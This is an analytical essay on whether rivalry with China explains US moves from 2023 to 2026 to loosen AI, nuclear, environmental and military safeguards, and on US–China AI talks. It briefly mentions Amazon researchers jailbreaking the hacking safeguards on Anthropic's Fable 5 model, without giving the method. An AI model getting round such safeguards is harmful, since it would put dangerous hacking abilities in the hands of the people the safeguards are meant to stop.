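The release of DeepSeek's R1 model cannot have caused Trump to repeal Biden's AI order, because he had promised the repeal more than a year earlier. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would cancel the order on his first day back in office. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise and said the order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Trump repealed the order on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Investors panicked about R1 only a week later, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day and Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call".

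Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on one day, including the order on AI. They covered subjects from racial equity to Covid testing, and most had nothing to do with China. A general fear of China could have led him to revoke the AI order, but his wider reversal of Biden's decisions is enough to explain it.

The repeal mainly took away the government's legal right to information, which is less than its supporters and critics often imply. Biden's order had told companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not make them pass a test or delay a release. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make these reports regular but never finished it. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately agreed in August 2024 to let the government's AI Safety Institute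 test their models, and those agreements survived the repeal.

R1 did influence other decisions. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices within about three weeks of R1's release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones. The centre tested DeepSeek's models for jailbreaks that year. R1 probably explains the interest in foreign systems. Dropping "safety" from the name fits the administration's earlier hostility to the word.

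These changes involved restricting or examining a Chinese product, and left the testing of American models roughly the same. R1 had a larger effect on the policy debate, because companies that opposed regulation had previously relied on forecasts of Chinese progress and could now point to a model that anyone could download.

### The fight over state laws

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz had promoted the moratorium partly as a way to beat China.

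Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, after a compromise he had negotiated with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn fell apart. Blackburn feared that the moratorium would block laws protecting children and musicians, and many Republican governors did not want to lose their powers. Still, the moratorium was a good opportunity to remove safeguards, and its supporters' failure to hold their own party together suggests that alarm about R1 was not enough to do so.

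The White House then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

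The order describes a race with "adversaries" for supremacy in AI, so in this case the decision-makers did cite the rivalry. But the order singles out Colorado's law on automated discrimination, which hardly affects frontier research. The Justice Department later intervened in a lawsuit that Musk's xAI had brought against the law, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. The administration's earlier promise to fight "woke" AI explains its interest in Colorado's law better than competition with China does.

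In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a request that did not itself change any rule. The framework's aims were mostly domestic. According to AP, the White House called on Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate people about AI.

States kept passing laws in the meantime. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, in the same month that Trump signed his order, after negotiating smaller fines than the legislature had approved. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In May 2026 the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but he signed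 it.

States may be less responsive to the argument about China because they have to deal with harm to their residents but get only a small share of whatever the country gains from a longer lead. If an AI system harms people in Connecticut, for example, the governor has to respond, even if the country as a whole benefits. California is the exception, with a larger share of the gains, because so many of the AI companies are there.

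The European Union has also postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of them and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. EU officials blamed both late technical standards and worries about competitiveness, and European companies face American rivals as well as Chinese ones.

### From 90 days to 30

By spring 2026, banks and other institutions were increasingly worried about the most powerful AI systems, and the White House drafted an order on vetting them. Under the May draft, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The draft ruled out any mandatory licence, although some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines.

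Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he cancelled a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026).

Reports give two other explanations. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Their absence could explain a postponement, but not why the text changed.

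Trump signed the new version on June 2 without a ceremony. Lennett compared the two texts and found them nearly identical, except that the new one cut the period to 30 days. According to PBS, a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for a fast-moving, highly competitive industry.

The signed order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up testing in three steps:

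1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can then volunteer a covered model for government access and help choose which trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get it early.

A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count. The order also never names China, though it refers to "adversaries" and American "dominance".

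This case comes closer than any other to showing that rivalry changed a rule. Trump cited rivalry with China when he changed his mind, and the text then moved in the direction that reason implies. But nothing suggests he had learned anything new about Chinese progress that week, and he said the United States was ahead. Overnight, however, he had been talking to different people. The executives may have persuaded him with the argument about China, in which case both explanations are partly right, or he may have used it afterwards because it sounded better than saying that Musk and Zuckerberg disliked the draft.

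The argument was stronger here than it is against most safeguards. If every American developer had waited the full 90 days before doing anything else with a finished model, they would have used up about 42 per cent of a seven-month lead. Waiting 30 days would use up about 14 per cent. In practice, developers would lose less time under either version, because they can refuse, offer less than the maximum, or run their own tests at the same time as the government.

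For the same reasons, the loss of protection is uncertain. Even the weaker order added a safeguard, because the government had no such framework before June. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that it gave officials too much power over companies that would not feel free to refuse. If companies do feel pressure to take part, the missing 60 days matter more than they would under a scheme that companies could ignore.

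### The suspended Anthropic models

Ten days later, the administration took a much harsher step when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The directive covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, because American export controls can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

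Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that block access to its strongest hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around these safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the same method could unlock similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government took no action against.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quoted one unnamed person who said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. It is unclear what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company, according to Fortune (2026). That is only weak evidence against the claim, because officials might have kept an intelligence matter to themselves.

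Others thought the directive reflected a grudge against Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, said he could not tell whether the later directive was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using American models.

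Fear of China does not explain why the ban covered Britons or, if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, why GPT-5.5 stayed available. A grudge explains why officials singled out one company but fits less well with how easily they relented. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that they lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The jailbreak is the simplest explanation for the timing, and a suspicion about China may have made officials react more strongly to it.

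Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Several news outlets suggested that officials also feared foreign competitors would gain ground while a leading American model was out of use. If both accounts are right, rivalry with China contributed both to the restriction and to its removal 18 days later.

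### The accord and the midterm elections

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with Trump. It is voluntary and relies mainly on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, though AP notes that it leaves room for future regulation. The most likely reasons for the accord are the attacks by AI agents over the summer and Amodei's call earlier in September for slower progress.

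The accord does not depend on Chinese companies accepting the same audits, so its signatories evidently did not think audits alone would make them lose their lead. But they gave up little, because nobody can enforce the accord. Trump's preference for "self-policing" also has more than one source. AP reports that he sees the industry as critical for global competition and as an engine for the American stock market, and either belief would make him reluctant to regulate it.

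Congress has moved further than the White House. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law that would make large developers explain publicly how they handle catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and set fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

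Both sponsors used the language of competition. Obernolte wanted the United States to continue "to lead the world in AI", and Trahan wanted it to set the global standard. A new bipartisan AI safety caucus in the House promises to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership. Politicians use this language to promote strict bills as well as lax ones.

Safety groups attacked the draft's preemption clause, and one of them ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The formal version, the FRONTIER Act, would still stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

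Then Democrats won the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On November 19, 16 days after the vote, Trahan announced that stricter state laws would survive under a revised bill. She was also considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The election is the best explanation for the revision, because Trahan now needed fewer Republican votes in the House, while the safety groups had been making the same objections since June and China's position in AI had not changed much. Trump could still veto the bill.

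An NBC exit poll suggests that AI mattered in that election. According to Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters said that "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor in how they voted for Congress. But the question combines two subjects, so someone angry about an electricity bill would give the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI. The result also doesn't show which way voters wanted policy to go. A September poll by AP and the research group NORC is clearer on that point, with 64 per cent of Americans saying AI was developing "too fast". Neither poll shows how many people would change their minds if they thought China would overtake the United States.

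### What hearings and surveys reveal

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted short passages into recurring themes and found three that industry witnesses raised and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building a technology that carries American values. She calls the third theme "AI nationalism".

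In her examples, speakers raised China for different reasons. William Dally of Nvidia asked senators to weigh security concerns and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned them not to copy Chinese regulation. Gupta's argument would work even if China were far behind, because it presents strict rules as un-American rather than harmful to U.S. competitiveness. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would spread the Communist Party's values.

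The study can't show that any of this changed a vote. Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often each theme appeared, so China may have taken up much or little of the 15 hours. She also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, explained why he did not expect a pause in AI development by comparing the industry to a gold rush, with everyone after the gold and few people enforcing rules. The comparison is about companies racing one another and would apply with or without China.

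In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about how they want AI to be regulated (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each person compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The random variation let the researchers isolate how much each feature affected people's choices.

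People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. That understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of the comparisons. The gap implies that when one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety about 60 per cent of the time. Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest. People in China also favoured safety, but so weakly that the result could be due to chance.

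These results suggest that American officials who loosen safeguards are not following public opinion, at least in the abstract. Political ideology made no difference to the preference for safety, but people with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Officials and executives mostly come from that group. However, the survey offered "technological innovation" as the alternative to safety. It did not say that choosing safety might let China win, so it can't show how strongly people would favour safety if they heard that argument.

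An older experiment did vary what people read about China. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told 2,000 Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. They then gave some a nationalist argument, others a warning about the dangers of an arms race, and others an appeal to common humanity. On average, people mildly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work with China to avoid the dangers. Those who read the warning favoured cooperation over investment.

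The experiment shows that describing the rivalry differently can affect what people want done about it, but its questions were about weapons spending, not safeguards on American companies. In a closer test, researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of participants that China does not require a 90-day safety review, then ask all of them whether the US should require one.

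## Nuclear, environmental and military safeguards

The Trump administration has loosened safeguards for power plants, construction and weapons more than rules for AI companies, partly because the country has had federal rules on reactors and pollution for decades but has never had many on AI.

Officials often cited AI when they changed these older rules, but that is a different reason from competition with China, because American companies would want more electricity even if China had no AI industry.

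| Change | What the safeguard did | What officials did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories, October 2024 | Required an environmental review of subsidised factories | Exempted many of them | None in the law; its sponsors cited national security |
| Reactor licensing, May 2025 | Let regulators take as long as they needed | Set an 18-month limit and ordered new rules | Power for AI; dependence on "geopolitical rivals" |
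| Old power plants, since May 2025 | Let states and utilities decide when plants close | Ordered plants to stay open | Risk of blackouts; demand from AI data centres |
| Data-centre permits, July 2025 | Required federal reviews and permits | Told agencies to speed them up or skip them | AI and technological leadership |
| Military AI, January 2026 | Required testing and certification before use | Let a board waive requirements that are not in law | A "race" with adversaries |

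### Faster reactor licences

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether companies may build and run civilian reactors. Its staff check, for example, whether a design could keep its fuel cool after losing power. An expert committee reviews some of their work, and opponents can challenge an application at a hearing.

In the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), Trump told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, decide on keeping old ones running within a year, and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The order names AI as one industry that nuclear power could supply, but most of its complaints are about the NRC's slowness. According to the order, only two of the reactors the commission has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation.

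Both reactors are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Their licence took nearly four years, and the first reactor began commercial operation more than 11 years after that. An 18-month review would have saved a little over two years on a project that took 15 years. Smaller reactors may be quicker to build, but faster licensing will do little for AI in the next few years.

Another order signed the same day lets the Energy and Defense departments authorise reactors on federal land, and an official said these could power "AI data centers", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. The NRC would have no direct role, so the departments that want the reactors would also judge whether they are safe.

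### The radiation rule

American rules cap the radiation dose for a member of the public at 100 millirem a year, about a third of what the average American gets from natural sources. They also require keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already under the cap. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe.

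In his order, Trump called the model unscientific and told the NRC to reconsider it. In July 2026 the commission proposed to drop ALARA but kept the model, because it found too little evidence for a dose below which radiation is harmless, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). Under the proposal, companies would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the cap.

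Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Reuters that the proposed rule change would expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money" (The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026)). The industry says it will keep doses low anyway. It has a financial reason to do so, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive (KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

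That incentive protects workers better than neighbours, because a company pays little when people outside its site receive a small dose. By a common estimate, an extra 100 millirem raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about 1 in 20,000. ALARA made companies reduce even small risks to neighbours whenever they could at reasonable cost.

### What the NRC has finished

In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data from Energy and Defense department projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics feared this would bypass independent review, and that the NRC responded by adding a statement that safety standards would stay the same.

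The next month the NRC published stricter timetables for licensing hearings. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), it dropped a plan to limit representation by people who aren't lawyers. That matters to local groups that can't afford a lawyer. Another November rule would end the requirement that the NRC send licence renewal applications to its expert committee. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) says the rule takes effect in February unless the commission receives significant objections.

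Staffing may matter more than any of these rules, because a fixed deadline is riskier when fewer experienced people have to meet it. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

Much of this programme is older than the current worry about AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) traces a new licensing route for advanced reactors to an act that Congress passed years before ChatGPT. In July 2024, under Biden, the NRC proposed another change, which exempts routine decisions from environmental assessments. National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) notes that this change is separate from Trump's order. AI's demand for electricity has given supporters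 of nuclear power a new argument and probably more urgency, but they already wanted most of these changes.

### Environmental reviews for data centres and chip factories

The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve or fund it. It doesn't forbid harmful projects, but a review can take years, and opponents can sue if the agency overlooks something.

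In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up this process for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) adds that chip factories and energy projects for data centres can also qualify. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*, agencies must create new "categorical exclusions", which are types of project that skip a full review. They must also speed up the Clean Water Act permits that developers need before filling in wetlands or streams.

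Trump's order replaced one that Biden had signed six months earlier. The Biden White House had set five principles for building data centres, including using clean power and protecting other customers from higher bills. Both orders were meant to promote American leadership in AI, so that aim alone can't explain why Trump dropped Biden's conditions.

The order's effect is probably modest, because many data centres on private land need no major federal permit. Local zoning boards, state air regulators and utilities have more control over them.

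Congress exempted some chip factories from federal environmental reviews in a law that Biden signed in October 2024. Factories planned with CHIPS Act subsidies had faced these reviews because they would use federal money. The law exempted factories that began construction by the end of 2024, received only loans or loan guarantees, or got grants worth no more than 10 per cent of their cost. Unions and environmental groups objected that chipmaking uses hazardous chemicals. Other pollution laws still apply, so exempt factories are regulated much like those that companies build entirely with their own money.

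Rivalry with China is a better explanation here than for the nuclear rules, because the subsidies were meant in large part to reduce dependence on Asian chipmakers. But members of both parties had wanted faster permits for years, some for pipelines and others for wind farms. In 2023 Congress set deadlines for environmental reviews of all kinds. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance another permitting bill, which Crowell & Moring says would also protect electricity customers from some costs of data centres.

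### Emergency orders for old power plants

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close in 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years planning replacements. State regulators and the regional grid operator had agreed that these would be cleaner, cheaper and more than sufficient. Just before the closing date, the Energy Department ordered the plant to keep running.

The department used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order a plant to generate electricity during a war or an emergency. An order that conflicts with environmental rules lasts at most 90 days, but the department can renew it. The department issued its seventh Campbell order in November 2026. Benesch counts more than 40 orders and extensions under section 202(c) since May 2025 in *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026).

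AI is part of the government's case for these orders. Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'* reports that the government cited the need to power data centres as well as the threat of outages. The White House's April 2025 executive order, *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid*, attributed a surge in electricity demand to AI data centres and new factories. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* quotes that passage, although the order itself seems to concern winter storms.

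On September 11 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the department had exceeded its powers. Judge Cornelia Pillard noted that the law first provides for voluntary planning, then for federal orders that a state or utility requests, and only then for emergency orders. She concluded that officials can use section 202(c) only when a serious shortage calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. Otherwise, she reasoned, the department could choose its preferred power plants in any state.

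The D.C. Circuit struck down an earlier Energy Department order on a coal plant, and the department issued a new one while it asked the full court to reconsider. The court refused on December 4 (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The government could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the owner had spent more than $300 million by November to keep the Campbell coal plant open. The owner wants customers in Michigan and ten other states to pay. The plant released about 2,000 tons of sulphur dioxide between its planned closure and the end of June 2026.

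Support for coal explains the orders better than AI's demand for power does. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* places them in a wider programme that includes nearly $700 million for coal plants and exports. The administration also committed about $4 billion to pay companies to abandon offshore wind farms that could have supplied more than 15 million homes. At typical household use, those homes would consume over ten times as much electricity as Campbell could generate running at full power all year. The wind farms would have taken time to build, as will many of the data centres.

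### The Pentagon's memorandum on speed

Defense officials have been the most open about putting speed ahead of caution. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "speed wins" and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment".

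AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system reliably do what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the word, which in government can also mean getting different offices to agree. Either way, he accepted more risk in return for speed, and the memorandum gives several instructions for doing so:

- The military should have the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in law.
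- Officials should weigh risks as if the country were at war.
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services should allow "any lawful use".

The 30-day target is a large change for a military that can take more than a year to certify a model for sensitive work. Some of that time goes on paperwork, and some on checking whether the model works and whether an enemy could tamper with it. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying, "we are blowing up these barriers".

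One of the memorandum's projects would use AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A mistake there could kill people, so testing matters more than for the office software the strategy also covers.

Hegseth repeatedly called military AI a race but never named China. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the strategy as one of three memoranda he issued that day to speed up military technology. He also had other reasons to cut testing. In May 2025 he reduced the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half, mainly to remove what he considered duplicated work. Still, the memorandum is stronger evidence than most political speeches that fear of falling behind affects safeguards, because it contains instructions for officials to act on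 that fear.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" conflicted with Anthropic's policies. The military was already using the company's Claude models on classified networks, under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei said such weapons might one day be necessary but current models were too unreliable for them. Pentagon officials replied that the law already set limits and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation.

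On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy could use to sabotage American systems. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said it included limits similar to Anthropic's. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

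Competition with China could explain why the Pentagon wanted fewer limits, but it explains the punishment poorly, because the ban threatened to take away some of the best models just after Hegseth had ordered the military to use the newest ones. A wish to stop suppliers from setting limits is a better explanation for the punishment.

### Autonomous weapons and the Chinese military

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and had its last major revision in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't always require a person to approve each attack, so it is looser than the limit Anthropic wanted.

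The January memorandum does not mention or repeal the directive. But it tells officials to bring existing AI policies into line with the new strategy, and the directive is a policy, not a law, so the new board could in principle waive parts of it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days. That would make a formal repeal hard to hide, but it might not reveal weaker reviews.

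Much less is known about how the Chinese military tests AI or who approves its use. Researchers at Georgetown University studied 343 of the military's AI-related contracts from 2020 and found purchases for uses including drones, target recognition and logistics. Contracts show what officers wanted to buy, but not whether it worked or how much autonomy commanders allowed it. Chinese defence researchers have written in journals about the danger of relying on untested AI in war, though their articles may not reflect official policy.

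At the United Nations, China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018. It defines these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they start, which would exclude most weapons anyone is likely to build. China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and the understanding on military AI that Bessent described is not in writing. Public evidence therefore can't show whether American testing puts the United States at a disadvantage, or whether China has loosened its safeguards in response to American ones.

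### Voters against data centres

While federal officials were trying to speed up construction, many towns voted to restrict it. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a count of 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. The only community it lists as siding with data centres is Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

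The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the result. The votes were local, and many of the measures were size limits or temporary pauses. A common limit was 25 megawatts of power demand per data centre. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough to run 12,500 Nvidia H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on a sixth as many chips, but the largest American data centres have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s.

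Voters' reasons were mostly local. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) found that people worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water, and about officials keeping projects secret. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 per cent voted for a 25-megawatt limit, even though Trump had warned that communities which rejected data centres would become "backwards and poor". Competition with China may matter to these voters in other ways, but it didn't persuade them to accept a large data centre nearby.

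The votes have had little effect on construction so far. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Future projects may be harder to build, especially if states adopt similar limits. Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures for a statewide ban on large data centres, and the governor-elect of Texas has called for an immediate pause.

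## Whether the two governments can agree on safeguards

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They have not published a signed agreement that limits what either country may build or how its military may use AI. The only evidence for some of the leaders' reported agreements is one government's account of a private conversation.

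| Meeting | What both governments announced | What only one side reported | What they left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That they had discussed AI risks | Each side's complaints about the other | A second round, which did not happen under Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing significant | Any way to check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New talks on AI | Nothing significant | Nearly all the details |
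| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | The US said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" | Who runs the channel and what triggers a warning |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No joint text on AI | The US reported an agreement on military decisions | What the agreement covers |

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, so this was easy to agree on.

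Trump and Xi agreed to new AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, as saying that talks show Washington where China is going with AI and help it understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. That is a sensible reason for Americans to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

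The first session of the AI dialogue took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. Both can reach their presidents easily, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

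*中美AI具体谈了什么？*, an essay by Wang Zhiyuan on the Chinese site Huxiu, connects the talks to a near miss that CNN reported two days before the session. In the spring, an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot's output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst rejected the report. The Pentagon declined to comment.

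Wang infers the connection from the order of the dates, which is weak evidence because the two leaders had agreed to hold AI talks four months before CNN's story. A channel for AI incidents might not have helped, because the Americans didn't know they had an AI incident until someone reread the report. An ordinary call to ask about the ship might have done more good.

On September 26 both governments announced the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They did not agree on a name for the talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue.

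### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on November 10. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

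After the Shenzhen meeting nine days later, he reported an agreement on military AI but described it in two ways. He first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version could require a person to approve every target a drone selects, while the second might let a commander approve an operation once and leave the rest to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the administration has not said which version it means.

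In Xinhua's account of the meeting, which Global Times (2026) carried, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or report that the leaders had agreed on anything about weapons. It doesn't contradict the other account, since human control of AI could include control in war. In 2024, by contrast, both governments reported the promise about nuclear weapons.

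Trump's account was broader than either. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump did not say what the regulations would require.

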